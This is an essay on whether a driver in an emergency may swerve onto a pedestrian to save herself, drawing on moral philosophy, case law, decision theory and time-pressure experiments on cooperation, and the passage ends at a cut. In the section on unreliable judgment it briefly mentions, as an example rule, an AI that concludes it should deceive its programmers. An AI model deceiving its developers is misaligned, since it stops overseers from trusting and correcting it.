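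Rand starts from the claim that a person's highest moral purpose is his own happiness. He should help others in proportion to their value to him, which is why a husband may rightly risk his life for his wife. A stranger deserves a general good will, as a human being who could achieve the same virtues, but she thinks it immoral to try to save a drowning stranger when the danger to oneself is great. She argues that an emergency is temporary and everyone in it aims to return to conditions in which people can live, so helping strangers do that doesn't take over the rescuer's life. Poverty and illness, however, are normal risks, and if every misfortune gave others a claim on him, he could never pursue his own goals. Rand allows a man to bring food and medicine to a sick neighbour, but only as an act of good will.

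The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* (2010) raises two objections to Rand's ethics that bear on emergencies. The first is that if people should help strangers because they recognise them as fellow human beings, they have the same reason to help somebody who is permanently disabled, even when there is no emergency. Rand wrote elsewhere that people who can't work must rely on voluntary charity. The second objection concerns harm, such as when someone spitefully steps on another person's gouty toes. An egoist has to explain why this is wrong by its effect on the person who does it, for instance by saying that injustice is bad for his character. But the act is unjust only because of what it does to the victim, who is also the one owed an apology.

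This second objection matters more for the road case, because all Rand's examples in the essay are about giving or refusing help. If braking counts as taking a risk for a stranger's sake, 8 percentage points is more than a minimal danger, and she would tell the driver not to brake. But the pedestrian was safe until the driver considered steering at him, so he isn't asking to be rescued. Rand's essay doesn't discuss whether people may save themselves by endangering someone else.

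### Emergencies that create duties

In Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a pond, the emergency adds to what a passer-by owes, since he owed the child's family nothing before it. Singer's principle in "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972) is that we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. He concludes that distance makes no difference, so people in rich countries must also give to famine relief. Rand and Singer agree that the passer-by should wade in, but they disagree about whether he has a duty to and whether the same reason applies to distant, lasting poverty.

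Many people who reject Singer's conclusion about famine still accept a duty of easy rescue, which requires someone to prevent grave harm when doing so involves little risk or sacrifice. French and German criminal law impose a similar duty, while English law generally doesn't punish a stranger who fails to help. An additional 8% risk of death is not small, so a duty of easy rescue wouldn't by itself require the driver to brake.

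Samuel Scheffler's *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) proposes a general limit on what morality can demand. His "agent-centred prerogative" allows each person to give her own interests up to M times as much weight as other people's. She may then choose an act that is worse overall, unless the loss to others is more than M times what she would lose by choosing a better one. In the road case, this amounts to setting the welfare weight w to 1/M. The driver may swerve if M is at least 3.5; otherwise she must brake. The prerogative applies in all conditions, so it doesn't suspend morality in an emergency. The driver has a greater claim to favour herself then only because she has more to lose. The prerogative also never lets her set w to zero, since M would have to be infinite.

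Shelly Kagan objected in 1984 that this prerogative permits too much, because it applies to doing harm as well as to failing to prevent it. Suppose, in a variant of the road case, that the load is rolling towards the pedestrian. The driver can shield him by stopping in its path, which would raise her own risk of death from 2% to 10% and lower his from 30% to 2%. If she drives on, the two risks are the same as if she had swerved in the original case. Most people would think it generous of her to stop and wouldn't condemn her for driving on, whereas swerving in the original case would move the danger from her to him. A single M can't distinguish driving on from swerving. To let her drive on in the variant but require her to brake in the original, we would have to add a separate, stricter rule against imposing risks.

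Such a rule can allow some imposed risks. Even braking imposes a 2% risk on the pedestrian, and ordinary driving imposes a tiny risk on everybody nearby. But defenders of the driver who swerves can't appeal to the permission to refuse a dangerous rescue, because she isn't refusing to rescue anyone.

### What courts have decided

In July 1884 the English yacht *Mignonette* sank in a storm, leaving four people in an open boat: Thomas Dudley, Edwin Stephens, a man named Brooks, and Richard Parker, a boy of seventeen or eighteen. They had no supply of water and no food except two tins of turnips. The summary *Regina v Dudley and Stephens* recounts that on the twentieth day Dudley and Stephens killed Parker, who was by then the weakest. Brooks refused to take part in the killing but joined them in eating the body. A passing ship rescued the three survivors four days later.

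The jury found the facts and left the judges to decide whether the killing was murder. Most of its findings favoured the accused. It found that the men would probably have died if they had not eaten the boy, and that he would probably have died before them. But it also found that there was no greater necessity to kill the boy than to kill any of the men.

In *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, Coleridge gave the unanimous judgment that the killing was murder. The defence relied on Francis Bacon, who had written that a man may lawfully push another off a plank to save his own life. Coleridge answered that Bacon cited no authority, and preferred the seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale, who held that a private person may kill to save his own life only in self-defence against an attacker. Coleridge denied that people always have a duty to preserve their own lives, since a captain may have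 to die for his passengers. He also asked who was to judge such a necessity and how anyone could compare the value of lives. Hecaton had said that the less valuable man should give way, but in the boat the men who stood to gain made the comparison and chose the weakest. Another judge, Grove, added that if the killing was justified and no ship had come, two of the survivors could justifiably have killed the third, and then the stronger of the two could have killed the other.

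The court sentenced both men to death, and the Crown commuted this to six months in prison. Coleridge had already written that judges must often "set up standards we cannot reach ourselves", and that the Crown should relieve the hardship through mercy rather than the courts changing the definition of murder.

If all four would otherwise have died, killing one to save three lowers the number of deaths. The judgment forbids this, though a person who gave every life equal weight might approve. No weighting of people's welfare can express Coleridge's prohibition. In the road case, swerving raises the total risk, so equal weighting already counts against it. But the driver doesn't set out to kill, and the law applies different rules to someone who only imposes a risk.

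English courts apply similar limits to duress, the defence of someone who commits a crime because of a threat. Hale held that a man ordered to kill an innocent person or be killed "ought rather to die himself". Hale's contemporary Hobbes would have excused the man completely. English law still follows Hale, and in *R v Howe* (1987) the House of Lords refused the defence to anyone charged with murder. For lesser crimes it is available if the threat was of death or serious injury and a person of reasonable firmness might have given in. Courts have extended the defence to threatening circumstances. In *R v Willer* (1986) a driver drove slowly along a pavement to escape a gang of youths who were threatening to kill him. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for reckless driving because the jury should have considered the defence. A driver's response must still be proportionate, which it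 can't be if the driver disregards the people on the pavement.

When an injured pedestrian sues a driver for negligence, a court ordinarily asks whether the driver took the care that a reasonable person would take. Under the sudden emergency doctrine, common in American courts, the court compares the driver with a reasonable person facing the same emergency. The driver can make a choice that looks mistaken in hindsight without being negligent, provided the driver's own carelessness didn't create the danger. In *Cordas v. Peerless Transportation Co.* (1941), a New York taxi driver with an armed robber in his cab jumped out while it was moving, and the cab ran onto the pavement and injured a mother and her two children. The court found he had not been negligent.

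The law goes about this far in tolerating self-preservation at strangers' expense, and it still requires some care. A reasonable person in an emergency is frightened and hurried, but she still cares whether she hits people. A jury could forgive a driver who swerved before she noticed a pedestrian. Her case would be much worse if she admitted that she saw him and decided he didn't matter, or if the other side proved that she had been driving too fast to stop. The doctrine rests in large part on the shortness of the time, which is a separate defence from the emergency itself.

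### How much the distinction settles

The German criminal code distinguishes justification from excuse. Section 34 justifies an act that averts a danger if the interest it protects substantially outweighs the one it harms. Section 35 excuses an unlawful act that averts a danger to life, limb or liberty from oneself or someone close, unless the person could be expected to accept the danger, for instance because she caused it. Taking the plank fits section 35 but not section 34. Swerving clearly fails section 34 because it removes 8 percentage points of risk and adds 28, so the driver could rely only on section 35.

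This explains why many people feel both that Dudley and Stephens did wrong and that hanging them would have been cruel. It also removes one common support for the argument from emergencies, because evidence that courts are lenient, or that almost anyone would have done the same, shows at most that the agent has an excuse.

But the distinction between justification and excuse doesn't determine which acts are justified. Bacon and Coleridge both understood it and still disagreed about the plank. Marshall discusses a hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a storm. On Ripstein's reading of Kant, the hiker wrongs the owner and has only an excuse. Marshall sees no reason why he should need an excuse, and Hume would agree. Even if the hiker has a justification, he may still owe the owner for the door. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a Minnesota court held that a ship's crew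 had acted properly by keeping it tied to a dock during a storm, but that the ship's owner had to pay for the damage to the dock.

To defend swerving, someone would have to show that the driver may value her own life at more than 3.5 times the pedestrian's, and that she may do so even when she is the one moving the danger onto him. A person could hold both views, but neither follows from there being an emergency. Even someone who held both would be far from accepting narrow rationality.

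An excuse also doesn't help someone who is still deciding, because expecting to be forgiven for swerving isn't a reason to think that swerving is right. And excuses apply to people acting under pressure. An engineer who programs a car to protect its occupant, however much that harms others, isn't under that pressure and would need a justification.

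## Does lack of time justify leaving other people out?

A driver can accept that a rational person may care about strangers, and that the pedestrian keeps his claims on her in an emergency, and still say that she had no time to consider him. Her argument has four steps:

1. Deliberation takes time, and in an emergency delay costs lives.
2. So someone in an emergency should drop whatever slows the decision.
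3. Considering other people's welfare slows the decision.
4. So she should leave other people out.

The second step is too strong. A paramedic who takes three seconds to ask about allergies before giving an injection slows the decision but may save the patient. The third step applies just as well to the driver's own welfare. Comparing a 10% risk to herself with a 2% risk also takes time, yet nobody concludes that she should ignore her own welfare. If speed were all that mattered, she would act on reflex without comparing any risks.

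### How long is it worth thinking?

Computer scientists who study decisions under time limits have a more exact version of the second step. The value of a computation is the improvement the agent expects it to make to her decision, minus its cost, which is usually time. If she looks only one computation ahead, the value of a computation c is:

V(c) = E[value of the best act after c] − value of the best act now − cost of c

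The agent keeps thinking as long as some computation has a positive value, then carries out the act that looks best. Callaway, Gul and colleagues trace this definition to Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald (1991) in *Learning to select computations* (2017). In their running example, an emergency manager must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. She can run slow simulations of the damage to each city, but she doesn't have time for all of them. A simulation that could not change her mind about evacuating has no value to her, however accurate it is. Callaway and colleagues also point out that looking only one step ahead can make an agent stop too soon. A single noisy simulation may seem not worth running because it can't show that a city is safe, even though two would have been enough to settle the question.

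Horvitz and Rutledge (2013), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, apply the idea to emergency medicine. They measure the harm of delay in micromorts, where one micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of immediate, painless death, and ask an expert how many each second of waiting adds for a patient. In one test of their program, Protos, the patient had either a life-threatening breathing problem, which called for dangerous ventilation therapy, or a minor one that usually clears up with little treatment. Protos refined its estimate of the probabilities for 20 seconds, stopped because further refinement was no longer worth the delay, and recommended against the dangerous therapy. When the researchers made delay less harmful, Protos continued for 40 seconds, until every probability still in range led to the same recommendation.

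How long to think and whose welfare to consider are separate questions. Protos has no life of its own to protect, so every micromort (a one-in-a-million chance of death) in its calculation is a risk to the patient.

A hard deadline complicates the rule. *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (2024), a paper on robot planning, explains that the usual value of computation doesn't carry over when a series of computations has to finish by a fixed time. The driver has both problems, since each moment of hesitation raises the risk and she can no longer choose once the car reaches the load.

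### The driver who can't see the shoulder

Suppose that the driver in the road case is impartial but can't see the shoulder without glancing to the side, and thinks there is a 20% chance that a pedestrian is there. If she swerves without looking, her own risk is 2% and she has a 20% chance of exposing somebody to a 30% risk, so the expected number of deaths is 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.08. If she brakes, it is 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.104. If she looks first, she can swerve when the shoulder is empty and brake when it isn't. The expected number of deaths is then 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.04, plus whatever the delay adds.

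Looking is therefore worthwhile only if the delay adds less than 0.04 expected deaths, or 40,000 micromorts. If each tenth of a second added 10,000 micromorts, a glance would be worthwhile only if it took less than four tenths of a second.

Here are the same sums for other chances of a pedestrian, assuming that a glance always reveals whether someone is there:

| Chance of a pedestrian | Swerve blind | Brake | Look first (before the cost of delay) | Most that looking is worth |
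|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.035 | 0.101 | 0.025 | 0.010 |
| 20% | 0.080 | 0.104 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 2/7 (about 29%) | 0.106 | 0.106 | 0.049 | 0.057 |
| 50% | 0.170 | 0.110 | 0.070 | 0.040 |
| 100% | 0.320 | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0 |

At a probability of 20%, an impartial driver with no time to look swerves, just as the narrow driver does, so an observer couldn't tell them apart. The argument from time is right about this case. Above 2/7, however, the impartial driver brakes without looking, while the narrow driver swerves in every row.

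A glance at the shoulder is worth nothing to the narrow driver in any row, because nothing she could see there would change what she does. So she can't honestly plead lack of time, since that would imply she would have looked if she had had another second.

A driver who is partial to herself, but not narrow, multiplies the pedestrian's risk by his welfare weight and by the chance that he is there. She brakes if the weight times the chance is above 2/7. With a weight of 1/2, for example, she brakes if the chance is above 4/7. Not knowing whether the pedestrian is there makes him count for less, but she leaves him out altogether only if she is certain that the shoulder is empty. Time pressure therefore limits how she counts other people but doesn't stop her from counting them.

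No driver could do these calculations while a lorry sheds its load in front of her, and even deciding whether to think takes thought. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) explains that finding the best sequence of computations is itself intractable. A good reasoner who insisted on finding it would probably do worse than one who never tried, because both would reach the same answer but the first would take longer. A little reflection on when to think can still work better than either extreme, but the driver needs to have done that reflection before she sets out.

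### Mill's almanac

Critics of utilitarianism, the view that acts are right insofar as they promote general happiness, objected that nobody has time to calculate the effects on everyone before acting. John Stuart Mill replied in *What Utilitarianism Is*, a chapter of his *Utilitarianism* (1863), that one might as well say Christianity can't guide anyone's conduct because nobody can read through the Old and New Testaments before every act. He argued that human beings have had their whole history to learn what different kinds of act tend to do, so a man tempted to commit murder doesn't have to start working out whether murder is harmful. Likewise, sailors can't wait to calculate the Nautical Almanac, the astronomical tables they navigate by, so "they go to sea with it ready calculated".

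If Mill is right, the third step of the argument fails. The rule "brake, and don't steer at anyone" takes no longer to follow than "save yourself", and it already allows for the pedestrian's welfare because the people who arrived at it considered him. Mill's standard requires a person to be strictly impartial between her own happiness and other people's.

But a driver could also have adopted a selfish rule years ago, deciding that she would always swerve. Mill's reply shows that lack of time doesn't force this rule on her, but not that the rule is wrong. To defend it, she has to return to the arguments from rationality and from emergencies.

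The comparison with navigation also makes moral rules look somewhat better tested than they are. Astronomers can check their tables against the sky every night, whereas hardly anyone has much experience of lorries shedding their loads. Mill admits that the received rules are imperfect and says that people can keep improving them indefinitely. But he rejects skipping the rules and testing every act directly against the first principle, which he would appeal to only when rules conflict.

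An emergency dilemma may be such a conflict, between "protect your passengers" and "don't endanger bystanders". The driver then also needs a rule, set in advance, about which takes priority. Mill recommends something similar for lying. He accepts that it is sometimes right to lie, for instance to keep information from a criminal, but thinks people should recognise the exceptions and, if possible, define their limits so that they don't spread.

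### Hare's archangel and prole

Hare (1978), in *Moral Conflicts*, turns Mill's reply into a theory of two levels of moral thinking. At the critical level, a person considers all the facts and looks for a judgment she could accept in the position of every person affected. At the intuitive level, she applies fairly simple principles learned from her upbringing and experience. Hare imagines an archangel, with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, who does everything by critical thinking in a moment. The "prole", by contrast, is incapable of critical thinking even at leisure and has to get his principles from others. Everyone resembles both to some extent.

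Hare holds that the right act is whatever the archangel would choose. An archangel driving the car would see the pedestrian, look for a choice she could accept either as the driver or as the pedestrian, and brake. Human beings come closest to her choices by training themselves in good principles, and they do worse if they try to think like archangels without the time or the ability. They select those principles beforehand through critical thinking. Because that thinking is impartial, the pedestrian's interests are counted in choosing the rule, even if the driver never thinks about them in the emergency.

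Hare thinks the principles should be simple because people can't learn very complicated ones, and because a useful principle has to cover many situations that are alike only in their main features. He asks anyone who would rather judge each case afresh to imagine driving after forgetting everything they had learned, and deciding from scratch at each moment what to do with the wheel and the brake.

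Hare also thinks that people under stress "cook" their calculations to suit themselves. Someone who lies to get out of trouble easily persuades himself that the lie does him a lot of good and others little harm. A driver who badly wants to live could just as easily decide that the pedestrian will jump clear. Hare cites no evidence for this observation about human nature, though psychologists have since tested experimentally whether having to decide fast makes people more selfish.

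A driver with poor judgment can do better by following a fixed rule, even when she has time to look. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a pedestrian is on the shoulder, and that glancing there adds 0.02 expected deaths through delay. Braking at once leads to 0.11 expected deaths. Looking first leads to 0.09, including those from the delay, if the driver never overlooks anyone. She swerves into any pedestrian she overlooks, so this figure rises by 0.01 for every 10% of pedestrians she misses. If she misses more than one in five, she should brake without looking.

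Hare doesn't want people to treat such principles as rules of thumb. An engineer feels nothing when he departs from a rule of thumb, but a decent person feels compunction about breaking a moral principle even when she is right to break it. Hare's example is the film *The Cruel Sea*, in which the commander of a warship must choose between dropping depth charges among survivors in the water and letting an enemy submarine escape to sink more ships. The commander drops the charges and is in anguish, and Hare says we would think worse of him if he weren't. Although he kills the survivors in a hurry for the sake of other people, he still takes them into account.

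*Two-level utilitarianism*, an encyclopaedia article, records a common objection to Hare's theory, that it undermines people's commitment to their principles. A driver who knows that her rule is only an approximation has a reason to doubt it just when it puts her in danger. Hare's compunction also partly answers this objection, because guilt makes the rule harder to drop. But Hare admits that principles loose enough to allow exceptions also allow what he calls "moral holidays".

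### When the judgment itself is unreliable

Yudkowsky's main argument in two posts from October 2008 is that people's moral calculations can be biased in their own favour. *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* proposes that people evolved to believe sincerely that they are acting for the good of the group when they are really benefiting themselves. He compares this to running on corrupted hardware. A distorted judgment doesn't feel distorted to the person who makes it, so she can't correct it by looking harder. His remedy is to forbid the acts that the distortion favours, such as cheating to gain power for the good of the tribe, even when it seems certain that the tribe would benefit. He still regards this as consequentialism, the view that results are what make acts right, because he bases the prohibition on the awful results people produce when they reason the other way.

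*Ethical Injunctions* makes the general argument that some acts are so seldom right that when one seems right, the person considering it has probably made a mistake. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that harming an innocent person is right in 1% of the cases in which someone considers it, and that a frightened person judges it right in 90% of those cases but also in 10% of the others. Out of 10,000 cases, the act will seem right to her in 1,080, and she will be wrong in 990 of these, or eleven times out of twelve. A flat prohibition therefore does better than her judgment unless the average good done by acting in a genuine exception is more than eleven times the average harm done by a mistake.

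Yudkowsky argues that if someone tries to correct for her own bias by calculating again, the second calculation may be as corrupt as the first. He says the people he has seen revising their ethics always make them more lenient, and that nobody should wait until she is really tempted before asking whether she is wiser than her rules. His model for an injunction is a rule that an AI still under development must shut down, without recalculating, if it ever concludes that it should deceive its programmers. In a road emergency, recalculating also takes longer than following the rule, so the argument from lack of time counts against recalculating.

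In the road case, the distortion wouldn't have to be large to change the driver's choice. A driver who would calmly put the chance that a pedestrian is there at 40% ought to brake, but if fear lowers her estimate to 20%, she will swerve and sincerely believe that she took him fully into account.

The argument depends on which way people are biased. Yudkowsky imagines minds that exaggerate the harm their self-interested acts do to others. They would need the opposite rule, to benefit themselves even when it seems to hurt the tribe. Otherwise they would refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen. He also doesn't extend the prohibitions to a society of AIs whose estimates are well calibrated, meaning that things they call 20% likely happen 20% of the time. But a person in fear of her life is more likely to be biased towards herself than towards others.

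### Deciding what to suspend

In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022), Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, asks which parts of normal life a person should put on hold. She wrote it for people who were exhausting themselves over the risks of AI. She says the answer depends on how long the emergency lasts and how well the person knows what to do. Skipping sleep may make sense if the next five hours matter most, but not if the next year does. Working overlong hours at a mind-numbing job can be sensible for someone who will certainly lose her home if she misses the mortgage payment, but someone without a reliable plan should stay closer to normal, even if the problem is serious and urgent.

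The sleep, exercise and friendships in these examples are mostly the chooser's own to give up, so the post doesn't justify sacrificing a stranger. Its principles can still help with the road case. The driver's emergency lasts a few seconds, so she can suspend many ordinary concerns, such as her conversation, her appointment and the paintwork. But she knows little about the grip of the tyres or who is on the shoulder, which by the second principle is a reason to keep to ordinary good driving.

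People may exaggerate how little time they have. One reader of Salamon's post admits to being attracted to emergencies because every move seems forced, as if somebody else had already made all the hard trade-offs.

### When a fixed rule gives the wrong answer

A rule chosen in advance will sometimes prescribe the wrong act. If there is a 5% chance that a pedestrian is present, a driver's rule of always braking results in 0.101 expected deaths, compared with 0.035 if she had acted differently.

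Hare thinks that philosophers make too much of such cases. In some collisions a seat belt increases the risk, for instance when the car catches fire and the driver would otherwise have been thrown clear. If belts reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increase it in 5%, he says, it is rational to wear one. This doesn't quite follow from the percentages alone, because if the harm in the 5% were twenty times as great as the benefit in the 95%, belts would do more harm than good. Hare's general principle avoids the problem by weighing both the size of the good and bad effects and how often they occur.

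The same method can improve the driver's rule. Suppose that half of all shed loads fall in towns, where the chance of a pedestrian is 60%, and half on motorways, where it is 2%. Always braking results in an average of 0.106 expected deaths and always swerving in 0.113, but braking in towns and swerving on motorways results in only 0.069. The better rule takes no longer to apply, because the driver already knows which kind of road she is on before anything happens. She can add only so many exceptions, because she has to learn each one and recognise it instantly, and a rule with forty exceptions would be as slow as calculating.

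There will still be cases that nobody foresaw. Hare's principles allow exceptions for this reason, and he says there is no philosophical answer to when a person should stop relying on them and think critically. It depends on how far she can trust her own abilities at the time. A driver with one second to decide and a strong interest in the result has little reason to trust hers.

Yudkowsky isn't sure that he can endorse absolute prohibitions either. He gives the hard case of Knut Haukelid, who sabotaged a Norwegian ferry during the Second World War to destroy heavy water bound for Germany's nuclear programme. The ferry's watchman discovered the saboteurs but agreed to say nothing, because he believed they were fleeing the Gestapo. Haukelid considered warning him, decided that it might endanger the mission, and shook his hand. The sabotage killed eighteen people. Yudkowsky thinks Germany very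 likely wouldn't have built a bomb anyway, but he can't bring himself to condemn the act. If Haukelid was justified, it wasn't by lack of time, since he thought about the watchman before deciding not to warn him. The argument from time says the driver may leave other people out of his thinking altogether.

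## Do people who must decide fast become more selfish?

Psychologists have run experiments that bear on Hare's claim that people under stress "cook" their moral calculations in their own favour. In a typical experiment, people receive real money and have a few seconds to decide whether to keep it or use it to benefit strangers. Researchers started from two opposite predictions. If selfishness is automatic and concern for others takes thought, people in a hurry should keep more. If cooperation is a habit that people override only when they have time to think, people in a hurry should give more.

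The experiments are also relevant to the third step of the argument from time, that considering other people slows a decision down. If that were true of most people, a deadline should reliably make them ignore others.

### The public goods game

Much of this research uses the public goods game. In a common version, four strangers have $4 each, and each privately decides how much to put into a shared pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and splits it evenly among the four. If everyone contributes all $4, each leaves with $8. If three players do so and the fourth keeps her money, she leaves with $10 and the others leave with $6 each.

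A player gets back half of each dollar she puts in, so contributing it costs her 50 cents, and the other three players get $1.50 between them. Contributing is therefore worthwhile if she gives other people's money more than a third of the weight she gives her own, which is close to the 2/7 in the road case. A narrow player contributes nothing. The players are anonymous and play only once, so they have no reputation to protect.

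Many psychologists think people decide in two ways, one fast and automatic and the other slow and controlled. Researchers set a short deadline to try to limit people to the fast one.

The psychologist David Rand, with Greene and Nowak (2012), reported ten studies of this kind in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* and concluded that people's first impulse is to cooperate. They found that faster players contributed more, but this could just mean that generous people decide quickly. In two of the studies, they therefore randomly assigned players either to decide within 10 seconds or to wait at least 10 seconds. Among college students who obeyed these instructions, the hurried ones contributed 15.31 percentage points more of their money.

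Rand and his colleagues explain such results with their social heuristics hypothesis. Cooperation usually benefits people in daily life, where they keep meeting the same friends and colleagues, so it becomes a habit. They bring the habit to a one-off game with strangers, where it doesn't benefit them, and drop it if they have time to notice the difference.

### The replication in 21 laboratories

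Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the student experiment in 21 laboratories across 12 countries, with 3,596 people. The laboratories committed to a method before collecting data, and David Rand advised on the design. People told to hurry contributed 0.37 percentage points less than people told to wait, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.60 points less to 1.86 points more.

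That comparison included everybody, whether or not they had kept to the time limit. The same comparison in the original student data gives a difference of 8.6 points in favour of the hurried group, but with an interval from −1.84 to 19, so even that experiment was compatible with no effect. When Bouwmeester and colleagues dropped everyone who had broken the time limit, as the original researchers had done, a large effect came back:

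| Who counts | Original experiment | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +8.6 points | −0.37 points |
| Only people who kept to the time limit | +15.31 points | +10.37 points |

The exclusions matter so much because only 34.1% of the people told to decide within 10 seconds did so, while 92.5% of the people told to wait did wait. Dropping those who missed the deadline can create a difference between the groups even if the deadline changes nobody's choice. For example, if each group had 100 naturally quick players who contribute 70% of their money and 200 naturally slow players who contribute 55%, dropping the slow players from only the hurried group would leave it with an average contribution of 70%, compared with 60% in the other group.

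1. Both groups contribute 60% on average, whatever the instructions.
2. In the hurried group, the 200 slow players miss the deadline and the researchers drop them. The 100 who remain contribute 70%.
3. In the waiting group, anyone can sit through 10 seconds, so all 300 remain and the average is still 60%.
4. The hurried group now looks 10 points more generous, though nobody has acted differently.

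Random assignment had made the two groups alike, but the exclusions undid that. In the Copenhagen laboratory, the exclusions also reversed the result. The 107 people told to hurry contributed 53.5%, and the 109 told to wait contributed 61.0%. Among those who remained after the exclusions, the 42 told to hurry had contributed 73.3%, and the 100 told to wait had contributed 60.0%.

The deadline could still have made the people who met it more generous by 10.37 points, but only if it also made the people who missed it less generous by roughly 6 points, because the average effect across the whole group was near zero. Bouwmeester and colleagues consider this possible but think selection is the more straightforward explanation.

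### Rand's reply

Rand (2017), in *Reflections on the Time-Pressure Cooperation Registered Replication Report*, suggests that players who missed the deadline may have become less generous. The replication had added a countdown timer to the screen at his suggestion. A player who saw it reach zero and found that she could still choose might have decided that her choice no longer counted, or resented being rushed. Rand acknowledges that he thought of this explanation only after seeing the results.

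He also argues that counting everyone dilutes any effect, since two thirds of the hurried group missed the deadline. If the deadline did nothing to those people, it could have raised cooperation among the rest by as much as 1.86 ÷ 0.341, or 5.45 points. This is correct, but dividing the other end of the interval by 0.341 also allows a drop of up to 7.6 points. The replication therefore rules out a large effect more convincingly than a small one, and it doesn't settle whether time pressure raises or lowers cooperation.

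Rand's other defence is a test for selection. The laboratories had measured players' trust in others, their experience of such games and several other traits. If the players who met the deadline were more generous because of those traits, adjusting for the traits should have shrunk the difference. Instead it grew slightly, to 11.8 points. This makes selection on the measured traits unlikely, but Rand accepts that people can be quick and generous for reasons nobody measured.

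Rand found a similar pattern in an earlier meta-analysis of 51 studies and 15,850 people. Time pressure raised cooperation by 4.3 points among people who kept to the time limits, but by only 1.3 points when everyone was included. Other ways of encouraging intuition had a clearer effect, so Rand still thinks deliberation undermines cooperation and attributes the weak results to the time limits.

According to *Is intuition really cooperative?* (2018), independent groups ran 12 of the 27 time-limit studies in that meta-analysis, and none of the 12 found that pressure increased cooperation. That paper's own experiment was designed to get more people to meet the deadline, and the paper presents it as the first independent evidence that time pressure does increase cooperation. The wording of the game may also matter. *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*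 (Cone and Rand, 2014) found an increase when the game was described as a competition, but none with the standard description.

These studies do not support the claim that hurried people are more selfish, though the claim that they are more generous is also weak.

### Charity and lifeboats

In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016), Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues tested both giving and moral judgment in 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Each person made four choices between keeping a small sum, $2.50 in the American version, and giving it to a charity such as UNICEF. About half had to choose within 7 seconds, and the rest had to wait 7 seconds before answering. The hurried group gave the money away in 44.1% of choices and the waiting group in 46.3%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

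The same people also judged four dilemmas in which someone could save several lives by sacrificing one, with 35 seconds as the dividing line between the hurried group and the others. Joshua Greene, who co-wrote the 2012 paper, has a theory that people automatically reject such sacrifices and need controlled thought to approve of them. If he is right, hurried people should approve less often. They approved in 48.6% of cases and the others in 45.3%, which again was not a significant difference. Some of the individual dilemmas did show an effect. When the only way to stop a trolley was to push a large stranger off a footbridge, 25% of the hurried group approved and 15% of the others did, the opposite of what Greene's theory predicts.

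In one of the four dilemmas, the chooser's own life is also in danger. As in the *Mignonette* case, the choice is whether to sacrifice one person to save the rest: an overloaded lifeboat will sink with everyone in it unless somebody throws out an injured passenger who will die anyway. Throwing him out seemed right to 46% of the hurried group and 51% of the others, a difference that was significant only after the researchers adjusted for age, gender and country. The difference is small, and people were judging an act on a screen rather than carrying it out, but the result does not suggest that haste makes people more willing to sacrifice others to save themselves.

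### Could the deadlines be too long?

Players who have read the rules beforehand can still do some thinking in 10 seconds, so Capraro and Cococcioni (2016), in *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, gave one group only 10 seconds to both read the rules and choose. Another group had to think for at least 30 seconds. Each player had 20 cents and could give any part of it to a partner, who would receive double that amount. Among the 837 people in the final sample, the hurried group gave away about 11 percentage points less of their money than the other group.

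Capraro and Cococcioni suggest that people's first impulse is selfish, that the habit of cooperating takes a few moments to come to mind, and that further thought can then weaken that habit. If so, cooperation would rise and then fall as people think longer, which would reconcile their result with Rand's. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for the full rise and fall.

Capraro and Cococcioni's experiment also has a selection problem. They removed everyone who failed questions about the rules, and people who had only 10 seconds to read the rules failed more often. This left 355 people in the hurried group and 482 in the other. They calculated that the difference would be insignificant only if the 127 "missing" people had passed on at least 60% of their money, which they think unlikely because the average was well below half. The calculation is reassuring, but it assumes that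 the groups differed only by those 127 people. People failed in both groups, and those who can understand a game in 10 seconds may differ in other ways from those who can understand it in 30.

A second experiment, with 1,157 people, used tiring mental tasks instead of a deadline. Overall, tired players cooperated as much as the others. Tiredness reduced cooperation only among the 231 people who had never played such a game, by about 11 points.

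### When haste strengthens what was already there

Time pressure can change different people in opposite ways, which an average can hide. In *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, Chen and Krajbich (2018) had people repeatedly choose how to divide money between themselves and someone else. Under time pressure, people already inclined to be generous became more generous, and selfish people became more selfish. When they had to wait, both groups shifted in the opposite direction.

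Chen and Krajbich explain this with a sequential sampling model. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* describes such models as ones in which a person accumulates noisy evidence for and against an option until the total reaches a threshold, and then acts. Chen and Krajbich add that a generous person starts nearer the threshold for giving and a selfish person nearer the one for keeping. With plenty of time, people can accumulate enough evidence about the particular choice to outweigh their starting point, but under time pressure they accumulate less, so the starting point has more influence.

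Suppose half the people in an experiment normally share in 70% of their choices and the other half in 30%. If time pressure moves the first half to 80% and the second to 20%, the average stays at 50%, and a researcher who looked only at averages would report no effect. The same researcher would find that haste increases sharing if most of the participants were generous, and that it reduces sharing if most were selfish. This could explain why average effects in this field are so often near zero and why the exceptions point in both directions, though it doesn't prove that this is what happened in the earlier experiments.

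On this account, when a lorry sheds its load in the road case, a driver who normally gives the pedestrian some thought will follow that tendency more strongly rather than become selfish. This supports Hare's advice to train good dispositions beforehand.

### Not looking

Haste most clearly does harm by affecting what people find out before they choose. In *I'm in a hurry, I don't want to know!*, Jarke-Neuert and Lohse (2022) offered students a choice between €8 and €5 for themselves. The choice also determined a bystander's payoff, but question marks hid the amounts. A student could reveal them with one free click, which showed that the bystander would get €2 if the student took €8, and €5 if the student took €5.

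Some students had unlimited time. Others had 8 seconds and lost €1 if they took longer. In a separate version, everyone could see the bystander's payoffs from the start, and the time limit was 5 seconds:

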